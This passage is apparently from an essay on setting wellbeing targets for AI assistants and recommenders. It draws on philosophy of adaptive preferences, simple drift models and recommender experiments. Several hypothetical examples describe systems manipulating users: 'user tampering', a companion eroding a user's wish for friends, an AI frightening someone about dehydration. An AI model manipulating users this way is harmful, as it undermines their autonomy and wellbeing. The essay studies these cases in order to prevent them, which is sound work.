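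Carroll and colleagues also propose a looser rule. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Under this rule, a tutor could change what a student values if the student would approve both before and after. The rule protects Derek and Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana off her sofa, because tired Diana objects. They suggest that if no helpful action meets the rule, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

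### When life without the system is worse, or unknown

People's needs can change in ways that are bad for them even without the system. In the drift model, the need of someone with no other company falls to 10 without the system. If a designer took that as the baseline, the system would supply 10, the need would settle at 18, and the person would remain almost as isolated as before. Aiming at the innate level of 50 avoids this, but 50 is what the person would need if they had enough company, which they don't. A designer who prefers 50 as the baseline therefore has to judge that people ought to have company.

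The researchers who ran the 2022 simulation would reply that safe shifts aren't meant as an ideal, that a departure from them is only a reason to investigate, and that designers can add other changes they trust to the list of safe shifts. They accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems. This is a reasonable case for using the baseline as a warning sign, but a wellbeing system also needs a target value.

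The baseline becomes harder to observe as more people use such systems. Earlier recommenders may already have shaped a platform's users, so the 2022 paper proposes inferring each user's initial preferences from their later choices, then simulating how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The estimates were somewhat less accurate than the paper's other forecasts, and they too rely on the assumed rule for how people choose.

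The drift model shows why some such assumption is necessary. As in the retraining example, a person with an innate level of 50 and a bias of 5 can look identical to one with an innate level of 75 and no bias. Varying the supply wouldn't separate them, because the reading r changes according to

r(next) = 0.75r + 0.2x + 0.05s* + 0.25b

The last two terms add up to 3.75 for both people. If both now read 75, the system has raised one person's need by 20 and left the other's unchanged, but no experiment on the supply can show whose need it raised.

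A period without the system could distinguish the two people. Suppose the first person arranged their own company and always got as much as they needed. Their need would slowly return to 50 and their reading to 55, while the other person's reading would stay at 75. Half of that return takes about 14 weeks, so a weekend without the system would reveal little. If the first person replaced the system with a similar one, even a long period might reveal nothing.

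Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about a system's influence on people where a no-system baseline is especially hard to establish. Companies could also measure people's needs before introducing them to a system, and keep a comparison group that doesn't use it. They would have to do this early, while there are still people whose needs no such system has shaped.

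## The view that the target should be set by human needs, whatever people are used to

A designer who gives isolated people more company than they have come to need is judging that people ought to have company. Some philosophers think this judgement does not have to rest on what people now want or on a forecast of how they would live without the system. They hold that people need certain things to live decently, even if they have stopped asking for them.

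### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses this fable to criticize utilitarian theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

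A learned target can become circular when a system lowers someone's need and then treats the lower need as evidence of how much is enough.

Elster accepts some kinds of adjustment, such as character planning, in which people recognise that some options are closed and deliberately reshape their wants to fit. Suppose someone moves away and can see old friends only once a month. A planner might learn to make the most of the monthly visit, but someone who adapts like the fox might decide that friends are overrated and stop visiting. Colburn (2011) reports in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster thinks adaptation happens "behind the back" of the person and tends to overshoot, while planning can fit wants exactly to what is possible.

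Colburn argues that Elster never draws this line clearly. Adaptation can't be suspect just because it is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also arise without our choosing them. Nor is a person's approval of a want enough to make it their own. In an example Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have causes the person is necessarily unaware of, which is the claim about hidden influence that Bruckner disputes.

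Elster treats wants that someone else has deliberately manipulated as a separate category from adaptive ones. A need for company that fell because a system misread it might therefore count as adaptive, while one that fell because a planner was saving money might count as manipulated. The person is short of company in both cases, so to protect them the designer needs a standard that doesn't depend on how the need fell.

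### Contentment in bad conditions

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but he denies that this person is doing well just because they are happy. He also distinguishes being satisfied from valuing, since someone can still value a thing they have learned to be happy without. An assistant that collects ratings and counts requests would miss this distinction because it never asks what the user values.

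Ratings can also mislead when things improve. In an example adapted from Sen, someone rates two evenings a week with friends at 6 and four evenings at 8. A year later they have become harder to please and rate the same options at 3 and 5. If they went from two evenings to four during that year, their satisfaction fell from 6 to 5, even though they rated four evenings above two both times. A system that tracked only satisfaction would count the extra evenings as a mistake.

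Real self-reports show a similar gap. In her 2000 chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum retells one of Sen's examples, a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, even though widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. The survey compares different people at one time, so it can't show that the widows' standards had fallen, but lowered expectations are a plausible explanation.

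Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, protected their food from flies, and protested to the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. A system that aimed to keep complaints low would have counted the programme as a failure.

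Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much, since it is often good to give up an unreachable dream, such as becoming a great singer. Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker, accepted lower pay for heavier work. Her case is different because people have a right to fair pay but no right to be a great singer. We therefore need an account of what people are entitled to in order to tell good adjustments from bad ones.

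### Thresholds and flourishing

*The Central Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) lists ten "central capabilities": life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be, and a "functioning" is actually doing or being it. Nussbaum holds that a decent society must bring every citizen above an ample threshold for each capability. Each nation sets its own exact thresholds, which should be demanding but achievable.

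Nussbaum lets people's habits support this minimum but not lower it. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference to have something on the list but disregard an equally habitual preference to go without it.

Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, also judges preferences by whether they are good for people, but gives the people concerned more say. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and likely to change if the person examined it and experienced better conditions. She starts from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and says that outsiders who want to help must work out the details with the people themselves. She also denies that people with adaptive preferences are irrational or lack autonomy, since they may be making reasonable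 choices from poor options.

### A floor in the drift model

Nussbaum's threshold resembles a setpoint because it gives a system a level to compare with a person's situation. But people's contentment cannot lower it. We can write it as a one-sided version of the squared formula for homeostatic goals:

score = −Σ wᵢ × max(0, floorᵢ − levelᵢ)²

The term max(0, …) is the shortfall, or zero if there is none. Suppose a person's need for company has drifted down to 30 units and they get 25. Measured against their current need, they are 5 units short and the score is −25. Measured against a floor of 50, they are 25 units short and the score is −625, which doesn't change as they get used to the shortage.

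The formula also matches Nussbaum's claim that a nation cannot make up for the lack of one capability by providing more of another. Company beyond what a person needs adds nothing to the score, so it can't cancel a shortage of sleep. But the weights still let the system trade one shortage against another. Nussbaum thinks leaving anyone below any threshold wrongs them, even when no better choice is available.

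The table shows the effect of limits on supply, with the same values as before (a = 0.2, k = 0.05 and an innate level of 50). The two planners look far ahead and read the need correctly. One receives a penalty of 10 for each unit it supplies, and the other receives a reward of 10. Each cell gives the level at which the need settles, followed by the supply.

| Limits on supply | Readings 5 too low | Readings 5 too high | Planner that pays | Planner that earns |
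|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 25 | 70, 75 | 10, 0 | 150, 175 |
| Floor of 40 | 42, 40 | 70, 75 | 42, 40 | 150, 175 |
| Floor of 50 | 50, 50 | 70, 75 | 50, 50 | 150, 175 |
| Floor of 50, ceiling of 60 | 50, 50 | 58, 60 | 50, 50 | 58, 60 |

A floor stops the downward drift, whether the drift comes from a misreading or from a wish to save money. The floor does not have to be exactly right, since one set 10 units too low lets the need fall by only 8. It also works for someone with no innate pull, whose need would otherwise keep falling but stops at 40 if the floor is 40.

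The floor doesn't prevent upward drift, because a person who gets 75 is already well above it. Nussbaum's theory sets a minimum and leaves open what should happen above it, so it contains no direct reason to stop at 60. Her rule about habits doesn't help either, because it discounts only habits of wanting less than the minimum. She does recognise that people adapt upwards, and notes in the 2000 chapter that privileged people get used to pampering and may be unusually discontented when it ends.

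A designer could set a maximum for one need using the minimums for others. Suppose someone has 100 units of free time and needs to spend at least 40 with other people. The assistant can then take up at most 60, and the person's need for its company settles at 58. This works only if the needs compete for something the system can measure. For example, dozens of short exchanges a day might take little time from friends but still leave a user less able to manage alone.

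Another possible ceiling comes from "capability security", the idea that people should be able to count on keeping a capability, which Nussbaum takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. Her example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who left an abusive husband. Vasanti's brothers lent her money but could demand it back at any time, while a loan from a women's organisation was safe as long as she kept working and paying. A user who needs 70 units of company and gets nearly all of it from one product is in the position Vasanti was in with her brothers' loan, because the provider could raise the price or close the service. This gives a designer a reason to limit dependence on the product even when the user has plenty of company now.

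### A wellbeing mode for language models

Anderson, Kumar, Tay and Vold defend a milder form of this view in their 2026 paper *Position*. They argue that providers of language models should give users the choice of at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. They cite Aristotle and Nussbaum to support the idea that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide to what is valuable, but they don't commit to either theory.

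One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable once. Over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and a system that scores each reply separately will never penalise them.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several training signals aimed at longer-term effects. The easiest to implement would score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. A harder method would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest would compare whole conversations by whether people later feel less regret or greater clarity. They also want opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. Researchers could evaluate a mode using established questionnaires alongside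 outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour in question.

The PERMA Profiler is a questionnaire that covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks how far people agree with general statements about their lives, such as that their life is close to their ideal. Both measure more than the mood of a single conversation, but neither gives the fixed standard that Nussbaum wants. For example, someone who has lowered their ideal to match their life can truthfully report that the two are close.

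Suppose a person's satisfaction in the drift model depends on the gap between their need and their supply. The planner that pays for each unit tapers supply to zero in about six weeks, when the need is still 23.5. The need then falls towards 10 while the person still gets nothing. A researcher who gave them a questionnaire in week six and again six months later would find that their satisfaction had risen. *Position* warns that people habituate and uses this to argue against optimising for momentary boosts, but habituation can also affect the answers to its follow-up questions.

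Questions about circumstances would come closer to showing whether someone meets a capability threshold. Researchers could ask how many friends someone saw last month, or whether they have anyone to call in the middle of the night. The answers depend less directly on what the person has learned to expect. But researchers would then have to decide how many friends are enough.

### Paternalism

A critic could say that a system with a fixed floor overrides people who know what they want. Suppose someone likes a quiet life and has an innate need for 30 units of company. If the system imposes 50 units on them, they get used to it and their need rises to 46. The floor has then caused the kind of drift the designer wanted to prevent.

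Nussbaum replies that the goal is capability, not functioning. She uses Sen's comparison of a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. A system that follows this principle would keep offering 50 units of company and let people decline. The person who likes quiet would take 30, and their need would stay at 30.

But offering company protects people less than supplying it. Suppose another person has an innate level of 50 but has learned to expect little, and always takes 5 units less than they need. Their need falls to 30 even though 50 units remain on offer throughout. Nussbaum can answer that this person lacks the full capability, because a real opportunity requires "internal capabilities", such as confidence and freedom from fear, as well as favourable circumstances. The assistant should then help the person become confident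 enough to accept more company. To do that, it has to judge which users decline freely and which have given up, and the appeal to capability was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

Nussbaum allows some exceptions. Adults may require certain functionings of children, as with compulsory schooling, because children need them to develop adult capabilities. A wellbeing system for children might therefore aim at the company they actually have. She also thinks governments must treat people with respect whether or not they ask for it. The philosopher Richard Arneson would also have governments push adults to live healthily, but Nussbaum rejects this because she values choice.

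Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by requiring explicit consent. Users would choose a mode in which the assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would give a short reason based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or leave the mode. *Position* concedes that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and proposes auditing all three.

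This answers the objection fairly well for people who know they want help. But Sen's contented but deprived person has little reason to switch on a wellbeing mode. If the floor applies only in that mode, it may miss the people whose expectations have fallen furthest. If it applies to everyone, designers can no longer rely on consent for much of their defense against the objection.

### Whose list, and whose culture

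Nussbaum calls her list a proposal, expects people to argue about it, and has changed it. In the earlier chapter, she describes giving property rights a much larger place after hearing how much they mattered to women in India. Scandinavian participants in her project persuaded her to add a relationship with animals and nature, while some South Asian participants thought this unimportant when people were suffering. She admits that the question is unresolved. People would probably agree more easily that everyone needs company, but they could still disagree about how much.

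Different countries may reasonably set different thresholds, so one worldwide number would be hard to defend. Nussbaum leaves the details to constitutions, courts and legislatures, which citizens can at least influence. A company that sells an assistant has no such authority, and it gains from a low floor if each conversation costs it money, or from having no ceiling if each conversation earns it money. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* entry, the most notable criticism of the capabilities approach is Alison Jaggar's complaint that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. Her complaint applies even more strongly if companies set the thresholds.

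Nussbaum answers critics who see the list as a Western imposition by arguing that recognising one's own adaptation has also helped people resist colonial rule. She quotes Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote in a British prison that Indians had come to accept their place like good servants in a country house. She also describes a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making it compulsory. The woman's case supports the distinction between wanting to live a certain way and wanting to take the choice away from everyone.

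Nussbaum gives people's informed desires a supporting role in justifying the list, but she recognizes a harder problem, which is that any political system could appeal to desires it had produced. She answers that human personality is partly independent of culture, and that desires for food, health, security and the use of reason persist even when conditions blunt them. In the drift model, this means that the innate pull k is above zero. That is very plausible for food, but we don't know whether it is true of reassurance from software.

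### Calling people's choices deficient

Even with an agreed list, outsiders can misjudge the people they want to help, and Khader describes three ways this happens. They may treat a choice between bad options as a deep preference. They may overlook a trade-off between different parts of a good life, as with a woman who accepts unprotected sex, at the risk of HIV, because refusing could endanger her income and physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one.

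An assistant that counted accepted conversations could make all of these mistakes. A user who turns down company in the evenings may work nights, may be giving up company for a year to pass an exam, or may belong to a religious community that values solitude. The count would be low in each case, and a system with a floor would record a shortage. Only the night worker is clearly short of options, and that person may need different working hours.

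In reply to the charges of paternalism and cultural imperialism, Khader says that outsiders and the people concerned deliberate together about what flourishing requires. She expects them to find common ground without anyone having to abandon their culture. She admits that people who really do not want to flourish remain a difficult case for her theory. A reviewer of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks why a preference should be called adaptive if the choice is rational in bad conditions and only the conditions need to change.

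Deliberation also creates a problem for anyone designing a setpoint. Khader's idea of flourishing is acceptable across cultures partly because it is vague, but a system needs a number, or at least a range, for how much company each user should have. Someone has to set that target and then revise it. If the assistant led the deliberation, it could steer users towards targets that were easy to meet, much as the child in the career example could choose which parent to ask. Users would be better protected if they discussed their targets with someone whose pay and performance scores did not depend on the answer.

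## The view that the way people change is what should be judged

An independent adviser could help a user choose a target, but the user's needs would keep changing, and someone would have to decide which changes the target should follow. Some researchers would judge each change by how it came about. They think no level of need is right in itself, so when a user goes from four requests for reassurance a day to seven, the target may rise to seven only if the increase came about in an acceptable way.

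### What people want to want

A meta-preference is a preference about another preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film, or dislike exercise, and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use the idea to criticise the baseline methods. Causal analysis may show that a recommender gave someone a new taste, but it can't show whether the person is glad to have it. A system that penalises every departure from a baseline will therefore prevent some changes that people welcome.

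People also have preferences about what they will want later. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. This differs from disapproving of a present taste, since people may disapprove of their guilty pleasures and still be happy to keep them. People also care how their tastes change. Most like developing new tastes through knowledge and experience, but object when someone else deliberately changes their tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin count this as manipulation even if the person knows it is happening.

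They suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it concludes that someone loves 1970s musicals and the person disagrees, it can treat the evidence for that conclusion as an anomaly.

An assistant with a learned setpoint could do the same. When the count reached seven, it would show the user the rise and ask whether they were content to need this much reassurance, and whether they wanted to need it a year from now. The target would stay at four until they agreed to raise it. If they said they wanted to need less, the assistant could help them cut down. Ashton and Franklin think it is also bad for a system to trap people in preferences they want to lose.

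### Changes a person can steer

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A target frozen at sign-up risks preventing legitimate changes, while a target that follows every change risks causing illegitimate ones.

On this view, whether a change in a person is legitimate depends on how it happens, whatever the result. Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love jazz. The third watches the jazz videos that a recommender keeps offering and becomes obsessed. Ammann accepts the first change, rejects the second and finds the third ambiguous. Ammann judges such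 changes mainly by how far people direct them themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect them, but offers this as a starting point and doesn't think it covers every case.

In the drift model, a biased reading moves a person's need from 50 to 70 without any deception, but the person can't steer the change if they don't know about it. A system that meets Ammann's standard would have to tell them. It could do so because Hardt's calculation from successive retrainings can show that the system is moving its own target. The person would also need a way to reverse the change, such as a period in which the system supplies a little less than they need.

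### Conditions on the whole path

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran treat the path of a person's preferences over time as the thing to control. They divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, but can only use policies that meet certain conditions.

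One condition is coherence, which limits conflict between the layers. Someone may take on more work to support their family and find that the hours are harming family life. If D measures the conflict at each step, θ is the person's preferences, s is their situation and γ discounts later steps, the condition is

Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ a chosen tolerance

Another is endorsement on reflection. At the end of the period, the person looks back with the preferences they then have, and their dissatisfaction with the path must stay below a tolerance. A third condition, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy:

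Δₜ = distance between expected θₜ with the system and expected θₜ under the baseline

Each of these distances must stay below a cap, and their sum must stay within a budget. The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what people want. The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect that person's ability to shape their own future.

Bounded influence is easy to calculate in the drift model. With a baseline need of 50 and a cap of 10, the biased system breaks the rule in week 14. Kanwal and Tran mean the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so it also stops slow changes. The budget has a different problem, because someone who stays 20 units above the baseline uses up 20 units every week, and a budget of 200 lasts only ten weeks. Any lasting change, including a good one, eventually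 uses up any fixed budget. The choice of baseline can prevent this. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor, so only the difference between the two would count.

They also separate the system's actions from the design around them. An assistant could answer every question well inside an app that sends lonely users a notification at bedtime. An audit of the answers alone would miss the notification.

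### A veto for every version of the person

Unambiguous desirability, the rule from Carroll and colleagues that stopped the trainer from nudging Diana, is a stricter test. Every version of the person that the system could bring about scores the system's policy π and inaction over the whole period, using its own reward function:

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every reachable θ

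Each version compares only its own two totals, so nobody has to decide whether a gain of 100 points for the later Bob outweighs a loss of 100 for the earlier Bob. If several policies pass, the system must not choose one if another of them would make some version better off and none worse off.

Over ten steps, the original Bob scores being left alone at 100. If the system shows him one conspiracy video, he scores the ten steps at 9 × 10 − 100 = −10. The policy fails because this is below 100, however much the later Bob would enjoy the videos. It would fail even if the original Bob objected far less and rated the video at 9 instead of −100, because the total would be 99. Inaction comes out best in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues work out the answer, if ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait case.

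Suppose the setpoint s is the amount of company a version of the person needs, and that version scores a steady supply of x units at −(s − x)². If the person would get 50 units from friends without the system, the version who needs 50 gives inaction a perfect score of zero and every other amount a negative score.

Suppose an isolated person gets no company without the system, and their need for it has fallen to 10. If the system can supply up to 50 units, it could produce versions of this person who need anything from 10 to 50. The version who needs 10 scores both no company and 20 units at −100, and gives any amount above 20 a lower score. The test therefore allows at most 20 units, although the same person would need 50 in better conditions. The version with the lowest expectations sets the limit, which brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. Giving the system more power to change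 people also adds more possible versions with a veto, even if the system never uses that power.

The test can also permit a change made by unpleasant means. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. The policy passes because every version of him scores it at least as high as leaving him alone. His own rating of each day falls from −1 to −5, since he now worries and still misses his aim. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

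Kanwal and Tran suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another, which would allow the man to object to being frightened. They criticize the test because inaction always passes it, so applying it would probably mean doing nothing in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and expected, and want rules for how a system uses it.

### Standards for the system's role

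Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that the target for a general-purpose assistant should be standards for being a good assistant, which society settles collectively, rather than the individual's preferences. They argue that training already works partly this way, because the people who rate chatbot replies mostly judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves.

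On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It lets their values develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating the person.

A standard for companions might require that people be no less able to manage without the product than when they began using it. If someone's need had risen from 50 to 70 and their friends could still supply only 50, that would be evidence of a breach, even if the person were happy with the product. Individual preferences could still determine when to talk and what about.

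The wording of such standards matters. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe a system told to "be helpful" that receives a request for answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers, and the instruction supports all three. They want representations of values to include reasons. They also suggest counting a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, which would help distinguish learning from drift.

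### A tutor and a companion

Suppose a pupil who liked easy books comes to want harder ones after a term with an AI tutor. Suppose also that a user who was content talking to an AI companion four times a day comes to want seven. Most people would probably welcome the first change and worry about the second.

Unambiguous desirability doesn't by itself separate the tutor from the companion. Suppose the pupil and the user both start out rating their old habit at 5 per step and the new one at 2, and later rate the old one at 1 and the new one at 8. Over ten steps, the starting version of each person scores inaction at 50 and the change at 20, so both changes fail. If the starting version rates the new habit at 6 instead, both pass. The result depends entirely on how people feel about the change beforehand. Plenty of pupils don't look forward to harder books, and a lonely user may well look forward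 to more company, so the test could forbid the tutor and permit the companion.

Kanwal and Tran's conditions do better:

| Condition | Tutor | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Met if the pupil wants to learn | Broken while the user still wants more friends, met once they stop wanting them |
| Endorsement at the end | Met | Met |
| Bounded influence | Met if a good human tutor is the baseline | Depends on whether the baseline is a close friend or no companion |
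| No added factual errors | Met if the tutor is accurate | Broken if the user comes to believe that the software misses them |
| Protecting future options | Met, since the pupil can now enjoy more books | Broken if the user's friendships lapse |

The endorsement test doesn't distinguish the pupil from the companion's user. The companion can even score better on coherence by wearing down the user's wish for friends, because the conflict disappears along with the wish. An honest companion may therefore fail only on future options, which seems to me the difference most people have in mind. The pupil can satisfy the new taste in any library, while the user depends on one company's product.

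But Kanwal and Tran specify the condition about future options least. They give no formula for it, and they apply it mainly when the system is unsure what someone wants, so a confident companion might give it little weight. Someone also has to decide which options matter. The user has lost some chances to see friends and gained the chance to talk at three in the morning. Judging that the loss outweighs the gain requires something like Nussbaum's list, so this view still depends partly on a judgment about what people need.

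### Approval that the system produced

A change may itself cause people to approve of it. After the long-range planner has lowered someone's need from 50 to 10, that person may have no regrets and so satisfy the endorsement condition. Kanwal and Tran can reply that all their conditions apply together, and that a limit on influence would have stopped the fall long before the need reached 10. They also mention requiring endorsement over a window of time. This helps most if the window includes a time before the system had much effect, or some months after the person stopped using it. However, people who stop may be unusually dissatisfied, so their answers need careful interpretation.

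Asking for approval can also shape the answer. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations it becomes difficult to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. An assistant learns little if it asks whether its company has become an important part of someone's life and records "yes" as one of their values. The test for errors and omissions has a similar weakness. The pupil who says, "I used to care only about finishing quickly, and I missed the characters," and the user who says, "I used to think only people could be good company," both sound as if they are correcting a mistake, but the companion may have suggested the user's correction. A human interviewer could ask for the user's reasons and check the facts behind them, which would at least catch a user's mistaken belief that the software misses them.

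Meta-preferences can drift too. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender could target meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy it would be to change them. Using preferences about meta-preferences instead only repeats the problem. Edelman and colleagues add that corrections of this kind rely on outside judgements about which preferences deserve weight.

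Keeping a record of what users originally wanted gives some protection against gradual change. Suppose a user in the drift model says at sign-up that they don't want their need to rise by more than 5 units. The biased system breaks this limit in week 6, measured from sign-up. But if the user instead compares each week with four weeks earlier, the largest rise they see is 3.7 units, so they never object. The system should therefore show people their original answer alongside their present one. They may still decide that the original answer was wrong.

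Most of these criteria are also hard to measure. *Constructive Alignment* leaves open how to represent the layers of preference, how to measure conflict between them, where to set the tolerances and which baseline to use. It also reviews research showing that people's stated preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Asking people how much company they want to need may partly create the answer. Kanwal and Tran reply that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly could get by with much less.

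I think a better reply is that auditors can check some parts of a process without measuring anyone's preferences. They can find out whether the system told the user that its target had moved, whether it asked before adopting the new one, whether it said anything false, and whether the user could turn the supply down. These checks would expose many illegitimate changes, though passing them wouldn't prove that a change was legitimate.

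Even a perfect test of how people change needs a starting target. If an isolated person signs up needing only 10 units of company, the system can follow every rule about change and still leave them with very little. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's existing path contains harm, such as addiction or discrimination, and that protecting the person's agency may then require intervention. Rules about change can help a designer decide whether the target may move from four to seven, but they don't show that four was the right place to start.

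## Do recommender systems change what people want?

The choice between the four views matters most if real systems change people a lot. If they barely change anyone, a target that follows current behaviour will stay close to one based on a baseline. Recommender systems, which select the posts, videos or articles people see next, provide much of the evidence because researchers have run experiments on them with thousands of real users.

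A recommender could change what people click, what they want or what they need, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Suppose a video site replaces half of its cookery videos with football. A user who picks at random will click on more football. Their wants have changed only if they would now pick more football than before from the original selection, and their needs only if they now feel worse without football than they would have before the swap. A wellbeing setpoint concerns needs, but recommenders record clicks, and most of the experiments measure political opinions.

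### Clicks are weak evidence of wants

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four. Some people got sets in which two videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got sets in which three did.

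Conservatives who saw the slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who saw the balanced ones. Random choices would have produced about the same difference, because the options were different. The difference among liberals was 6 points. The slant therefore changed what people watched, but these differences are not evidence that it changed their tastes.

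Participants' opinions hardly changed. Two groups in the third experiment became slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The average viewing time was 23 minutes, so Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from months or years of exposure.

Records from a working news app also show a gap between what people say they want and what they click. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests users stated with the articles the app recommended and the articles they opened over six months. Stated interests matched reading better than chance but covered only part of what people read most. When the app had logged recommendations for the day of a click, the clicked article was among them 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a baseline built from recommendations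 on the same dates. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines and search.

Recommenders nevertheless depend heavily on behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) discusses a simplified ranking formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted comment three times as much. The formula also subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news. Brown argues that a system can learn little from such signals about which desires people endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wishes they spent less time on their phone can have the same clicks as someone who wants more to read.

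### A model in which users can resist

Simulations can track wants directly because the researchers decide how wants change. Kasirzadeh and Evans used early simulations to study "user tampering", in which a recommender changes its users to earn more reward later. The 2022 simulation of preference penalties studied a similar incentive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) ask in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* whether users could protect themselves by consuming less.

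In their model, a person's opinion x lies between −1, firmly against something, and 1, firmly in favour. The person starts with an innate opinion x₀, and the platform keeps recommending content with position u. If the person clicks, their opinion becomes

x(next) = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

If they ignore the recommendation, it becomes

x(next) = (αx₀ + βx)/(α + β)

The innate opinion has weight α and the current opinion has weight β. In the main simulations α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, so the content gets the remaining 0.55. Suppose someone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at 1. Their first click moves them to 0.10, their second to 0.32, and they settle at 0.375. If they then stop clicking, their opinion moves back to −0.39, −0.73 and −0.88 over the next three steps.

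Mollabagher and Naghizadeh divide time into blocks (eight steps each in the simulations) and compare three rules for when to click. The table shows the results of each rule for this person. The score is calculated assuming that each click is worth 1 to them, with equal weight on their average number of clicks per step and on how far their opinion ends up from −1.

| User's rule | Clicks per block in the long run | Opinion at the end of a block | User's score |
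|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 | 0.375 | −0.19 |
| Halve the clicks after each block | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Make 3 fewer clicks per block if the opinion has moved by 0.1 or more | 2 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The third rule gives the user the best score, while the platform earns most from a user who always clicks. But the figure of −0.99 doesn't show how much the opinion swings within each block. The two clicks at the start push it up to 0.32, and six steps without clicking bring it back. A researcher who surveyed this person only at the end of each block would conclude that the platform had almost no effect.

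Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that opinions return to their innate position. They require α to be at least as large as β, so someone who stops clicking loses at least half of their remaining shift at every step. They base this on the idea that people tend to return to a baseline after temporary changes. If α were zero, the opinion would move all the way to the recommended position and stay there after the person quit, much as a need with no innate pull stays wherever the system has moved it. The third rule also works only for people who remember what they used to think.

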